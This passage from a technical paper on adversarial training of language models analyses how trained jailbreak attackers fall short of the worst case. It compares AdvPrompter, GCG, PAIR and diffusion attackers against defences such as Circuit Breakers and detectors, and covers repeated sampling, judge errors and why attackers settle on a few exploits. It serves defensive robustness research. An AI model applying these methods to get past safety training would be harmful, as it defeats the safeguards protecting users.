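A small example shows how the three terms combine. It has two equally common requests and two prompts, A and B. For request 1, A has a loss of 0.9 and B a loss of 0.3. For request 2, A has a loss of 0.2 and B a loss of 0.6. The attacker's sampling rule gives each prompt a probability of at least 10%. The attacker also cannot tell the requests apart, so it writes A with the same probability for both, which makes the effect of sharing as strong as possible.

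If the attacker could choose a separate strategy for each request, it would write the better prompt 90% of the time, for expected losses of 0.84 on request 1 and 0.56 on request 2. A shared attacker that writes A with probability $a$ has an average loss of $0.45+0.1a$, so its best choice is $a=0.9$, which gives 0.84 on request 1 but only 0.24 on request 2. If training stops early, at $a=0.5$, the losses are 0.60 and 0.40.

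| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Family gap | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Amortization gap | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Optimization gap | 0.24 | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| Attacker's expected loss | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The optimization gap for request 2 is negative because the half-trained attacker still writes B half the time. Further training would raise the average loss from 0.50 to 0.54, which would look like progress to a developer who watched only the average, but B would then appear in only a tenth of the defender's training prompts.

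The shortfall also depends on how many prompts the developer draws. With $a=0.9$, ten independent prompts for request 2 include at least one B about 65% of the time, so the highest loss among the ten averages 0.46, compared with 0.24 for a single prompt.

*Amortized Variational Inference* (Margossian and Blei, 2023) shows that a shared model can match separate optimization under two conditions: some function must map every input to its own optimum, and the model must be flexible enough to represent that function. No such function exists if two identical inputs require different outputs. This problem does not arise with a fixed defender, because the worst-case loss depends only on the request, and any fixed rule can choose among prompts that tie for the highest loss. A large enough attacker could therefore close the amortization gap. During adversarial training, however, the attacker has to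 keep up with a changing defender, and any lag is part of the optimization gap in the decomposition. This lag explains part of AdvPrompter's drop in success against fine-tuned defenders.

For some statistical models, Margossian and Blei close the gap by giving the shared function more information. In one time series, the best answer at each step depends on both the current observation and the previous one, and a function that receives both can be exact. In other models, such as hidden Markov models, extra inputs are not enough. For an attacker in adversarial training, the missing information is the defender's current state. The gap also depends on how a network processes its inputs. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) analyses a network that summarizes $n$ observations by averaging their features. One component of its amortization gap shrinks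 in proportion to $1/n$, or to $1/n^2$ if the network also averages products of features.

### Adversarial distributional training

Few experiments have trained the same model against both per-example and amortized attacks. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, did so for image classifiers. Their main concern was that a classifier trained on one attack algorithm may overfit to it. They therefore replaced the single worst perturbation of each image $z_i$, with label $c_i$, by a distribution $q_i$ over allowed perturbations:

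$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{q_i}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim q_i}\big[L(\theta;\,z_i+\delta,\,c_i)\big]+\lambda H(q_i)\Big\}.$$

The entropy $H(q_i)=-\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim q_i}[\log q_i(\delta)]$ measures how spread out the distribution is, and $\lambda$ weights it. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its probability on the worst perturbation, and the method would reduce to ordinary adversarial training. Dong and colleagues prove a version of Danskin's theorem to justify solving the inner problem before each update of the classifier.

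They solved the inner problem in three ways:

- **Per-image optimization.** Each image has its own Gaussian, squashed so that no pixel changes by more than the limit. Seven gradient steps, each using five samples, adjust its means and variances for the current classifier.
- **Gaussian generator.** One network reads an image and outputs the means and variances directly.
- **Noise-driven generator.** One network reads an image along with random numbers and outputs a perturbation. It can represent more complicated distributions, but nobody can compute their entropy exactly, so training uses a lower bound on the entropy.

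Both generators are amortized attackers that train alongside the classifier, with each model taking one gradient step per batch. Other researchers had found that a generator given only the image could do poorly, so Dong and colleagues also gave theirs two gradients of the classifier's loss, one at the original image and one after a large single-step attack with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). These gradients give the generators information about the current classifier that a prompt-writing attacker normally lacks.

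The classifiers were wide residual networks, a standard design for image recognition. Dong and colleagues tested each with six attacks and counted an image as correct only if the classifier labeled it correctly under all six. The comparison includes ordinary adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD). The figures are percentages.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, robust | SVHN, robust |
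|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.91 | 48.26 | 24.49 | 73.38 |
| Per-image optimization | 86.89 | 50.56 | 27.13 | 75.55 |
| Gaussian generator | 87.82 | 50.04 | 26.87 | 75.00 |
| Noise-driven generator | 88.00 | 49.81 | 26.80 | 74.13 |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and SVHN is a set of house-number photographs. Robust accuracy has improved a lot since 2020. The strongest of ten CIFAR-10 classifiers tested in *Auto-ART* (2026) reached 70.69% under the same perturbation limit. Dong and colleagues' comparison of inner solvers is still informative because they held the classifier and most of the training set-up fixed.

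Amortization lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.52 and 0.75 percentage points for the two amortized methods, but both still outperformed PGD training. Per-image optimization took nearly five times as long per epoch as PGD training, while the generators took roughly half as long as PGD training.

A difference of half a point is hard to distinguish from noise. With 10,000 test images, sampling error alone is about half a point for each accuracy, although using the same images for every method makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Per-image optimization did better on all three datasets, which suggests a small real advantage. But when Dong and colleagues used a different training loss, TRADES, the order depended on the loss's setting. At one setting, the Gaussian generator produced a robust accuracy of 50.78%, compared with 49.05% for per-image optimization. At another, the Gaussian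 generator produced 54.09% and per-image optimization 54.21%.

Dong and colleagues suspect that their main experiments fell slightly short because the generator had too little capacity to learn suitable perturbations for every image. That would be an amortization gap. The explanation fits Cremer and colleagues' results with larger encoders, but confirming it would require comparing generators of different sizes. The restriction to Gaussians was probably not the main limit, since the noise-driven generator can represent more distributions than the Gaussian one and did no better.

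The choice of objective seems to have mattered more than amortization. Dong and colleagues also trained a generator with the same architecture to output a single perturbation per image, following an earlier method called L2L. The classifier trained against it had 47.14% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, compared with 51.26% for the classifier trained against the Gaussian generator. But they could not reproduce L2L's published results, so they used their own training settings, which may not have suited the method.

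Dong and colleagues also varied the Gaussian generator's entropy weight $\lambda$ (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1). Larger weights generally gave more spread-out perturbations and a more robust classifier, until the weight became too large and robustness fell. A positive weight deliberately widens the family gap by accepting a lower expected loss for more varied perturbations. Up to a point, then, the classifier became more robust when the attacker's average perturbation was further from the worst case. They attribute the benefit to variety. Perturbations from the learned distributions were further apart on average than those from repeated PGD runs (1.95 compared with 1.56), and training on them gave the classifier a flatter loss surface.

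### Why the attack gap cost so little robustness

To measure the attacks themselves, Dong and colleagues froze five classifiers and retrained the generators against each. The per-image attack used more steps and samples in this test than in training. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in percent, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Classifier under attack | Per-image attack | Gaussian generator | Noise-driven generator |
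|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0.00 | 9.24 | 9.83 |
| Trained with PGD | 49.97 | 50.46 | 50.36 |
| Trained with per-image optimization | 51.96 | 52.71 | 52.82 |
| Trained with Gaussian generator | 51.62 | 52.85 | 52.72 |
| Trained with noise-driven generator | 51.46 | 52.76 | 52.48 |

The generators left the undefended classifier correct on more than 9% of images, while the per-image attack left it correct on none. The generators trailed the per-image attack by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points against the robust classifiers. Adversarial training soon moves a classifier away from its undefended state, so the large gap probably applied only near the start of training. Even then, the generators could fool the classifier on about nine images in ten, which gave it many adversarial examples to learn from.

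The shape of the loss probably explains why the gap shrank. If the loss is nearly linear in the perturbation $\delta$, it is approximately $L(\theta;z,c)+g^{\top}\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient at the original image. The worst perturbation then changes every pixel by the maximum amount $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign:

$$\delta^\star=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

The generators receive $g$ as an input, so on a smooth enough classifier they have little left to learn. Dong and colleagues found that their training made the loss surface smoother. An undefended classifier has a more irregular surface, where repeated steps find perturbations that a single pass misses.

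The timing of the gaps was also favourable. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, measured how close the inner solutions came to convergence during training on images. They found that well-converged solutions were essential for robustness in the later stages but unnecessary early on, when they could even be harmful. *Amata* (2020) applies the same idea to save time, starting with a few large attack steps and later using more, smaller ones. A generator that is weak against an undefended classifier and strong against a robust one roughly follows this schedule automatically. The evidence is indirect, though, because Dong and colleagues retrained the generators for the attack comparison, so the table does not show how large the gaps were while the classifier was learning.

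A small gap in loss can also correspond to a larger error in the solution, because near a smooth peak the loss falls with the square of the distance from the top. Rohleff and Schropp use this to bound the effect of a persistent inner error on VAE training. The gradient of the outer objective eventually falls to a level at most proportional to the square root of the combined amortization and optimization gaps. Making the gaps 100 times smaller therefore improves this guarantee only tenfold. The argument assumes a single smooth peak near the encoder's answer. This assumption has no direct counterpart for prompts, which are discrete and may include several unrelated maximizers.

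A gap in the inner solution can ruin the defence completely, as it did in the single-step training that Mądry and colleagues tried. Dong and colleagues trained a classifier on FGSM attacks, and it classified 79.86% of images correctly under FGSM but only 0.12% under a 20-step PGD attack. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) links this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, to the quality of the inner solution. A single step finds the worst perturbation when the loss is locally linear but can miss it otherwise.

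The opposing goals of the two models explain how such a gap can grow during training. Averaged over requests or images, the attacker's expected loss equals the worst-case loss $\Phi(\theta)$ minus the total gap, $G(\theta,\phi)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[A_x(\phi)\big]=\Phi(\theta)-G(\theta,\phi).$$

The defender is trained to reduce the left-hand side. It can do so by lowering $\Phi$, as intended, or by raising $G$, which makes it harder for this particular attacker to fool but no safer. The classifier trained on FGSM evidently raised $G$. In the table of attacks, the generators' shortfall is also larger against classifiers trained with generators (1.0 to 1.3 points) than against the one trained with PGD (0.4 to 0.5). Classifiers that adapt to their attackers would produce this pattern, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

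All these comparisons use the strongest known attack in place of the true worst case, and a later attack can be much stronger. For example, a defence called feature scattering kept 70.85% accuracy under the 20-step PGD attack but only 37.45% under an attack on the classifier's internal features.

The image generators had the classifier's current gradients and a fairly smooth loss surface, but prompt-writing attackers usually have neither. The half-point gap on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence about the gap for language models, which has to be measured by comparing trained attackers directly with stronger searches.

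## Estimating and reducing the shortfall in language models

Nobody knows the highest loss that any allowed prompt could reach against a language model, so researchers cannot measure a trained attacker's shortfall directly. They compare the attacker with a stronger attack instead. Let $A$ be the attacker's average loss, and $S$ the average loss of the prompts that the stronger attack finds. If both attacks stay inside the allowed set, $S$ cannot exceed the worst-case loss $\Phi(\theta)$, so

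$$\Phi(\theta)-A\ \ge\ S-A.$$

The measured gap $S-A$ is therefore a lower bound on the true gap. A measured gap of zero may mean either that the learned attacker is close to the maximum or that the other attack is weak. Most experiments report attack success rates instead of losses, but the same reasoning applies when both attacks get the same number of attempts.

### Comparisons with per-prompt search

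With only one attempt, AdvPrompter succeeded much less often than a separate search for each request. On training requests to Vicuna-13b, an open chat model, Paulus and colleagues measured a success rate of 48.7% for AdvPrompter and 95.4% for one such search, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). However, GCG's prompts were mostly unreadable, and AdvPrompter's training penalized unreadable text. AutoDAN, a search with a similar penalty, reached 80.3%, so a fairer estimate of the gap is about 32 percentage points. With ten attempts, AdvPrompter reached 81.1%, about the same as one AutoDAN search, and took far less time.

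Much of an attacker's shortfall can come from poor training. AdvPrompter succeeded on only 7.7% of test requests against Llama-2-7b-chat within ten attempts. Paulus and colleagues then trained another copy, first on prompts that a search had found against Vicuna-13b and then as usual, and it reached 46.1%. The attacker's size and the set of training requests were the same, so at least 38 points of the original shortfall came from the training procedure rather than from using one model for all requests.

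Limbach and colleagues provide the most useful recent comparison. They used the diffusion attacker described earlier, which learns from pairs of better and worse prompts. They took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and used six from each of its ten categories for training and four for testing. Almost every attack got 512 responses from the defender per request. An attack succeeded if at least one response scored above 0.8 on StrongREJECT, a judge model whose scores run from 0 to 1.

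The table gives success rates in percent. PAIR is a search in which an ordinary language model proposes and revises prompts. The untrained attacker is the diffusion model before any training against a defender.

| Defender | GCG, held-out | PAIR, held-out | Untrained attacker, held-out | Trained attacker, held-out | Trained attacker, training requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 80 | 65 | 53 | 90 | 88 |
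| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82 | 85 | 68 | 97 | 87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with detector | – | 23 | 30 | 65 | 55 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 73 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0 | 12 | 25 | 72 | 62 |
| Circuit Breakers with detector | – | 0 | 20 | 57 | 35 |
| Latent adversarial training | 10 | 12 | 23 | 45 | 55 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 0 | 17 | 23 | 53 | 57 |

The Circuit Breakers defence trains a model to produce incoherent text when a request is harmful. The last two defenders trained on perturbations of their internal representations instead of written attacks. A detector is a separate model that replaces harmful answers with a refusal. GCG needs gradients, so it could not run against the defenders with detectors.

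On held-out requests, the shared attacker beat both searches against every defender the searches were run against. The measured gap is therefore negative, even though a flexible enough per-prompt search should in principle do at least as well as any shared attacker. This shows that the searches fell far short of the maximum, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the attacker's own shortfall.

The equal budgets also count only part of each method's computation. GCG ran 500 optimization steps per request before producing the final responses that counted toward its budget. PAIR made 512 parallel first attempts with a single optimization step, which left almost no room for revision. The attacker trained for up to six cycles on about 15,000 scored prompts each, or about 1,500 per training request, but none of this training used the held-out requests.

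The same method can also train a separate attacker for each request. Comparing those attackers with the shared one would show how much of the shortfall comes from sharing, much as Cremer and colleagues did for image models. To save computation, the main experiments trained only one attacker per defender.

### New requests and new defenders

A second comparison tests whether an attacker has learned a general map or memorized prompts for its training requests. Across the eight defenders, the trained attacker succeeded on an average of 64% of training requests and 70% of held-out ones. Limbach and colleagues attribute part of the difference to easier held-out requests, since other attacks also tended to do slightly better on them. The untrained attacker succeeded on about 36% of the requests in each set.

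Against the two defenders trained on internal perturbations, however, the attacker did 10 and 4 points worse on test requests than on training requests, while most of the other attacks did better. This might be a sign of overfitting, but with 60 training and 40 test requests, a difference of 10 points is about one standard error. The drop was much clearer for AdvPrompter, whose success rate on Vicuna-13b with one attempt fell from 48.7% on training requests to 19.5% on test requests.

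A small difference between training and held-out requests is compatible with a large shortfall, because an attacker can miss the same exploit on both.

Testing an attacker on other defenders shows how much it depends on the one it trained against. Limbach and colleagues found that attackers transferred poorly between defenders of very different robustness. Attackers trained on weak defenders failed against strong ones, and those trained on strong defenders did worse than they could have against weak ones. The first failure matters more for adversarial training, which is meant to make the defender much more robust.

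Transfer can also reveal incomplete training. An attacker trained against the target could in principle learn the same parameters as a transferred one, so it should do at least as well. But the Qwen-trained attacker beat the GLM-trained one on GLM-5.3-Flash, so the GLM attacker's training evidently missed a better available solution. This evidence is limited because the difference was only three of 40 requests, and because training maximizes the average score rather than success over the 128 attempts at each request.

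### What repeated sampling can recover

The formula for independent samples from the diffusion generator applies to any trained attacker. Suppose each attempt on a given request uses a new prompt and a new response, and succeeds with probability $\alpha$. Then at least one of $N$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^N$. An attacker that succeeds on 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts ($1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$). For small $\alpha$, reaching a 95% chance takes about $3/\alpha$ attempts, or 150 in this example.

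These calculations require the attempts to be genuinely different. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a run in which the same prompt was sent 100 times to a defender with its randomness switched off, so the attempts differed only through small irregularities in the hardware's processing. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct responses divided by $N$, which should be close to 1.

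The success probability also varies between requests, so calculating from the average can overstate how many requests repeated attempts will break. Suppose $\alpha$ is 4% for half the requests and zero for the rest. The average is 2%, but 100 attempts break only 49% of requests, compared with 87% if $\alpha$ were 2% for every request. AdvPrompter's results against Vicuna-13b fit this pattern. Its single-attempt success rate on test requests was 19.5%, which would imply 89% after ten attempts if all requests were equally hard, but the actual figure was 67.5%. On a related model, Vicuna-7b, Paulus and colleagues found that the gains levelled off at around ten attempts.

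*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) handles this variation by treating each request's success probability as unknown and drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1. If its parameters are $a$ and $b$, the expected share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\alpha)^N\big]=\frac{B(a,\,b+N)}{B(a,b)},$$

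where $B$ is the beta function. For large $N$ this falls roughly as $N^{-a}$, much more slowly than the exponential decline for a single fixed $\alpha$. Extrapolation is still risky. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success under repeated sampling did not follow a fixed power law and that the hardest requests determined the outcome at large budgets. Leaving out requests that remained unbroken after about 10,000 attempts made a defender look easier to break than it was.

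Success over many attempts can change even when the average success rate per attempt does not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sampled responses from two Llama 2 chat models under 49 decoding settings. Success on a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, which make responses the most random. But success over 49 attempts rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

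When Limbach and colleagues trained a PAIR attacker against Circuit Breakers, its average harm score on training requests rose from 0.073 to 0.313, but its success rate at the 0.8 threshold fell. They suspect that the attacker had learned to ask for less harmful things, which the defender answered more often. Maximizing average loss can thus move an attacker away from the worst case.

Repeated sampling cannot close the gap in practice when the attacker gives an exploit almost no probability. Suppose the attacker nearly always uses an exploit with a loss of 0.3 and writes a worse one, with a loss of 0.9, once in a million attempts. Ten attempts produce at least one harmful response 97% of the time, so the attack looks almost perfect. But 1,000 attempts have only a 0.1% chance of including the worse exploit, so the highest loss found will almost certainly be 0.3, and a defender trained on these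 prompts will almost certainly get no examples of the worse exploit. Sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens can reduce the worse exploit's probability to exactly zero.

In an experiment by Beyer and colleagues, optimizing prompts increased attack success more than sampling additional responses did. With unmodified harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, success rose from 46% with 50 responses to 65% with 1,000. Prompts optimized to make the first word of the response less predictable reached 84% with only 50 responses.

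### How judge errors distort the gap

All these measurements depend on a judge. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate for single attempts, $t$ the share of harmful responses that the judge correctly flags, and $f$ the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

If $t$ and $f$ differ between two attacks, the judge's errors can hide a real gap in success rates. Suppose a per-prompt search truly succeeds on 50% of attempts and a trained attacker on 30%, and the judge correctly flags 90% of harmful responses to both. If it also flags 5% of harmless responses to the search and 30% of those to the attacker, the measured success rates are 47.5% and 48%. The judge's errors can also create a false gap. If both attacks truly succeed on 40% of attempts and the judge still flags 90% of harmful responses,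 false-positive rates of 25% for the search and 5% for the attacker give measured success rates of 51% and 39%. Such differences are plausible because nonsensical prompts may draw confused responses that a judge wrongly flags as harmful.

Repeated sampling makes false positives more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, an attack that never causes harm will appear to succeed on 99.4% of requests after 512 independent attempts, so the success rate no longer distinguishes strong attacks from weak ones. When Limbach and colleagues lowered the success threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, their attacker's success on held-out requests rose to 100% for seven of the eight defenders. The lower threshold includes more partly harmful answers, but probably also more false positives.

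The human study shows how large the judge's errors can be. One of the researchers labelled responses that had scored above 0.8, without knowing which attack or defender had produced them. For the untrained attacker against Circuit Breakers, the success rate was 36.7% under the judge and 11.7% under the human labels, an overstatement of 213%. This was the most extreme case, based on only 65 flagged responses, and it does not apply to the attacks in general.

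For other combinations, the researchers labelled a sample and corrected the success rate. If a fraction $\hat p$ of the labelled responses is truly harmful and request $z$ has $K_z$ flagged responses, its estimated chance of a real success is

$$1-(1-\hat p)^{K_z}.$$

With $\hat p=0.3$, the chance that at least one flag is correct is 30% for one flagged response and 97% for ten, assuming the judge's errors are independent. If the judge makes the same error on every response to a request, ten flagged responses may be no better evidence than one. After correction, the trained attacker still clearly outperformed the untrained one.

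The results were more mixed under a second judge, HarmBench. On held-out requests to Circuit Breakers, training raised the attacker's success rate by 47 points under StrongREJECT, the judge used in training, but by only 10 points under HarmBench. Against the defender with continuous adversarial training, the rate rose by 30 points under StrongREJECT and 25 under HarmBench. Some of the gain against Circuit Breakers may therefore be specific to the training judge, although HarmBench could also be wrong.

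*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) audited judges with 6,642 human labels and found accuracy only slightly above chance. The labels covered only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged. This excluded most obvious refusals, so accuracy on all responses would be higher, but the flagged responses determine success rates. In one comparison, correcting for false positives moved Best-of-N, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request, from the highest success rate to the lowest. Averaging several judges did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

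*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) leaves open how many of the additional successes from repeated sampling are real. An informal manual review put the success rate at 42%, which suggests that many are.

### Refining the attacker's prompts

Refinement, a short search that starts from the attacker's output, is a compromise between using the attacker's prompts unchanged and searching from scratch. If the search turns the attacker's prompt $p_0$ into $p_K$ in $K$ steps and keeps a change only when the loss rises, then

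$$\ell(\theta;x,p_0)\ \le\ \ell(\theta;x,p_K)\ \le\ \max_{p\in P(x)}\ell(\theta;x,p).$$

The improvement is also a lower bound on how far the original prompt fell short of the worst case for that request. During training, a developer can therefore refine prompts for a small sample of requests to check whether the attacker is falling behind.

The search estimates losses from randomly sampled responses, so choosing the prompt with the highest estimate biases the result upward. Suppose 20 candidate prompts all have a true loss of 0.2, and the judge scores five responses to each as harmful or harmless. About 70% of the time, at least one candidate will appear to have a loss of 0.6 or more. Scoring the chosen prompt again on new responses removes this bias.

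A trained attacker can also make the search much faster. AutoDAN ran ten times faster with AdvPrompter, largely because it typically evaluated 48 candidates at a time instead of 512 and needed fewer passes. Paulus and colleagues tested this on only 20 requests.

Whether to refine a prompt or draw more samples depends on $\alpha$. Beyer and colleagues calculated that one optimization step takes as much computation as sampling 35 to 392 responses, depending on the method, and about 92 for GCG. If $\alpha$ is 2%, at least one of those 92 samples would succeed 84% of the time, so sampling should come first. If $\alpha$ is one in 100,000, the chance is only 0.1%, and refinement is the better choice if it can raise $\alpha$ substantially. Of the five search methods that Beyer and colleagues tested, only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced better prompts as the search went on.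 Much of the others' apparent progress came from having more chances to succeed.

Refinement also tends to stay close to its starting point, so if the attacker always begins with the same exploit, a short search will usually find a better version of that exploit and miss unrelated ones. Starting from several different prompts helps only if the attacker can produce them.

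## Why attackers settle on a few exploits

Trained attackers often become less varied as they become more successful, until most of their prompts use a few exploits. Three features of training contribute to this: the reward does not depend on variety, the usual KL penalty preserves the reference model's bias toward some prompts over others, and sampling reinforces exploits that are already common. Most of the theory comes from research on training language models to solve problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. It applies to attackers because a judge that marks attacks as successes or failures provides the same kind of reward.

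### A reward that takes no account of variety

For a fixed defender and seed request, let $r(p)$ be the average score the judge gives prompt $p$, which is the loss $\ell(\theta;x,p)$. Training on reward alone optimizes a distribution $q$ over prompts to maximize $\mathbb{E}_{p\sim q}[r(p)]$. An attacker that always writes the same highest-scoring prompt already achieves the best possible score.

If several exploits maximize the reward, any mixture of them scores equally well. For example, if ten exploits succeed every time, an attacker that uses only one of them scores 1, and so does an attacker that uses all ten equally. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that the reward's gradient does not push either attacker towards the other. Which one training produces therefore depends on where training started and what happened during it.

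When exploits differ even slightly in reward, an attacker that varies them lowers its expected reward. If nine exploits succeed 90% of the time and a tenth succeeds 91% of the time, the only optimal attacker uses the tenth every time. This solves the inner maximization exactly, since a single maximizer is enough to attain the worst-case loss. But training a defender on this attacker's prompts exposes it to only one of its ten weaknesses.

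### What a KL penalty preserves

With the usual KL penalty, the objective for one request is

$$J_\beta(q)=\mathbb{E}_{p\sim q}[r(p)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard solution, the tilted distribution:

$$\pi^\star_\beta(p)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p)\,e^{r(p)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{p}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p)\,e^{r(p)/\beta}.$$

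It starts from the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. To see why it is optimal, solve the formula for $r(p)$ and substitute the result into $J_\beta$. This gives

$$J_\beta(q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^\star_\beta).$$

The first term does not depend on $q$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $q=\pi^\star_\beta$.

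The constant $Z$ cancels when comparing two prompts:

$$\frac{\pi^\star_\beta(p_1)}{\pi^\star_\beta(p_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p_2)}\;e^{(r(p_1)-r(p_2))/\beta}.$$

If the rewards are equal, the exponential factor is 1 and the ratio is the same as in the reference model. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same formula for whole problem-solving strategies, so the formula also holds for exploits as long as the prompts within each exploit earn equal rewards.

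Suppose the reference model uses exploit A with probability 0.1 and exploit B with probability 0.001. Both always succeed, and every other prompt fails. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimal attacker succeeds 45% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, it succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. In both cases it uses A 100 times as often as B. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that weakening the penalty does not make the rarer option more likely relative to the common one.

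B still becomes more common in absolute terms under the penalty. As failures disappear, their probability moves to the two exploits in proportion to the probabilities they already had, so B's rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The chance of seeing B at least once in 100 attempts rises from 10% to 63%. If training reached this optimum, the attacker would still produce A far more often than B, but it would produce both more often than the reference model does.

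Differences in reward concentrate the attacker on fewer exploits when the penalty is weak. If one exploit earns 0.1 more reward than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by $e^{1}\approx 2.7$ when $\beta=0.1$, but by $e^{20}$, nearly 500 million, when $\beta=0.005$. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that common settings define a concentrated target distribution, so an algorithm that collapses onto one kind of solution may be optimizing its objective correctly.

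A stronger penalty can preserve variety, but sometimes the model then solves far fewer problems. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested several weights on a model with half a billion parameters. On one task, a weight of 0.3 kept a diversity score at 0.93, compared with 0.91 before training, and the model solved 83% of problems within eight attempts. On another task, the model solved only 21% with the same weight, compared with 82% for a method that rehearsed solutions found earlier in training.

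### Reverse KL and mode-seeking

Training with the penalty minimizes the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^\star_\beta)$. This divergence averages over the attacker's prompts, so it grows when the attacker writes prompts that are unlikely under the target distribution $\pi^\star_\beta$. An exploit that the attacker never uses contributes nothing to the average. The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star_\beta\,\|\,q)$, averages over prompts from the target distribution instead, so it becomes very large when the attacker leaves out one of the target's exploits.

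For this reason, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mode-covering, where a mode is a region of high probability. In a small example, the target puts equal weight on two exploits, and the attacker's limitations leave it only two possible strategies. Lower divergences are better.

| | Exploit A | Exploit B | Failing prompts | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
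|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow attacker | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| Broad attacker | 30% | 30% | 40% | 1.18 | 0.46 |

The narrow attacker scores better than the broad one under reverse KL because the broad one writes so many failing prompts, but it scores worse under forward KL because it almost never uses exploit B.

This preference appears only when the attacker cannot match the target. A flexible enough attacker can reduce the reverse KL to zero by reproducing the target, including all its modes. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore argue that the usual intuition about mode-seeking is a poor guide to this kind of training, and that the shape of the target matters more than the direction of the KL divergence.

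Dymetman replies, in effect, that the limits of real language models matter. A model can reliably write one successful prompt just by learning the right next token at each position, but to reproduce all successful prompts in the right proportions, it has to coordinate its choices wherever the prompts branch.

Dymetman demonstrated the problem on sequences of three tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of three. A sequence succeeded if its first and last tokens matched, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The trained model generated the last token based only on the middle one, so it could not represent all nine successes without also producing failures. With $\beta=0.2$, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. The ideal distribution, which is the reference model restricted to successes, gives about 49% to the other six successes. With $\beta=0.1$,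 the trained model put 97% on just one sequence.

The same model could have covered more sequences, but only by succeeding less often. The version with the lowest forward KL from the ideal distribution succeeded 39% of the time, barely above the reference model's 35%. An attacker with billions of parameters is far more flexible, and nobody has shown how much such limits constrain it. Dymetman presents the argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

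### How sampling favours common exploits

The tilted distribution describes the result of ideal training, but actual training learns only from the prompts the attacker writes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, compares the prompts within each group. In a group of 16, exploit A from the earlier example appears at least once 81% of the time, and exploit B 1.6% of the time. When B is missing, it gets no direct reinforcement, even though it would have earned the same reward. Because probabilities add up to 1, raising A's probability also tends to lower B's.

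Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the model while leaving out a rare success. Let $K$ be the group size, $\mu$ the probability that a prompt succeeds by any exploit and $\tau$ the probability that it uses the rare one. Since a group with identical scores produces no update, the probability is

$$(1-\tau)^K-(\mu-\tau)^K-(1-\mu)^K.$$

With $\mu=0.101$ and $\tau=0.001$, this happens in 80% of groups of 16. It happens in only 18% of groups of two, because most of those contain only failures, and in 37% of groups of 1,000 prompts, because very large groups are more likely to include B. Plyusov and colleagues saw a matching pattern when they trained a language model on mathematics. Training with groups of eight led to a higher success rate on a single attempt than training with groups of two, but a lower success rate within 256 attempts.

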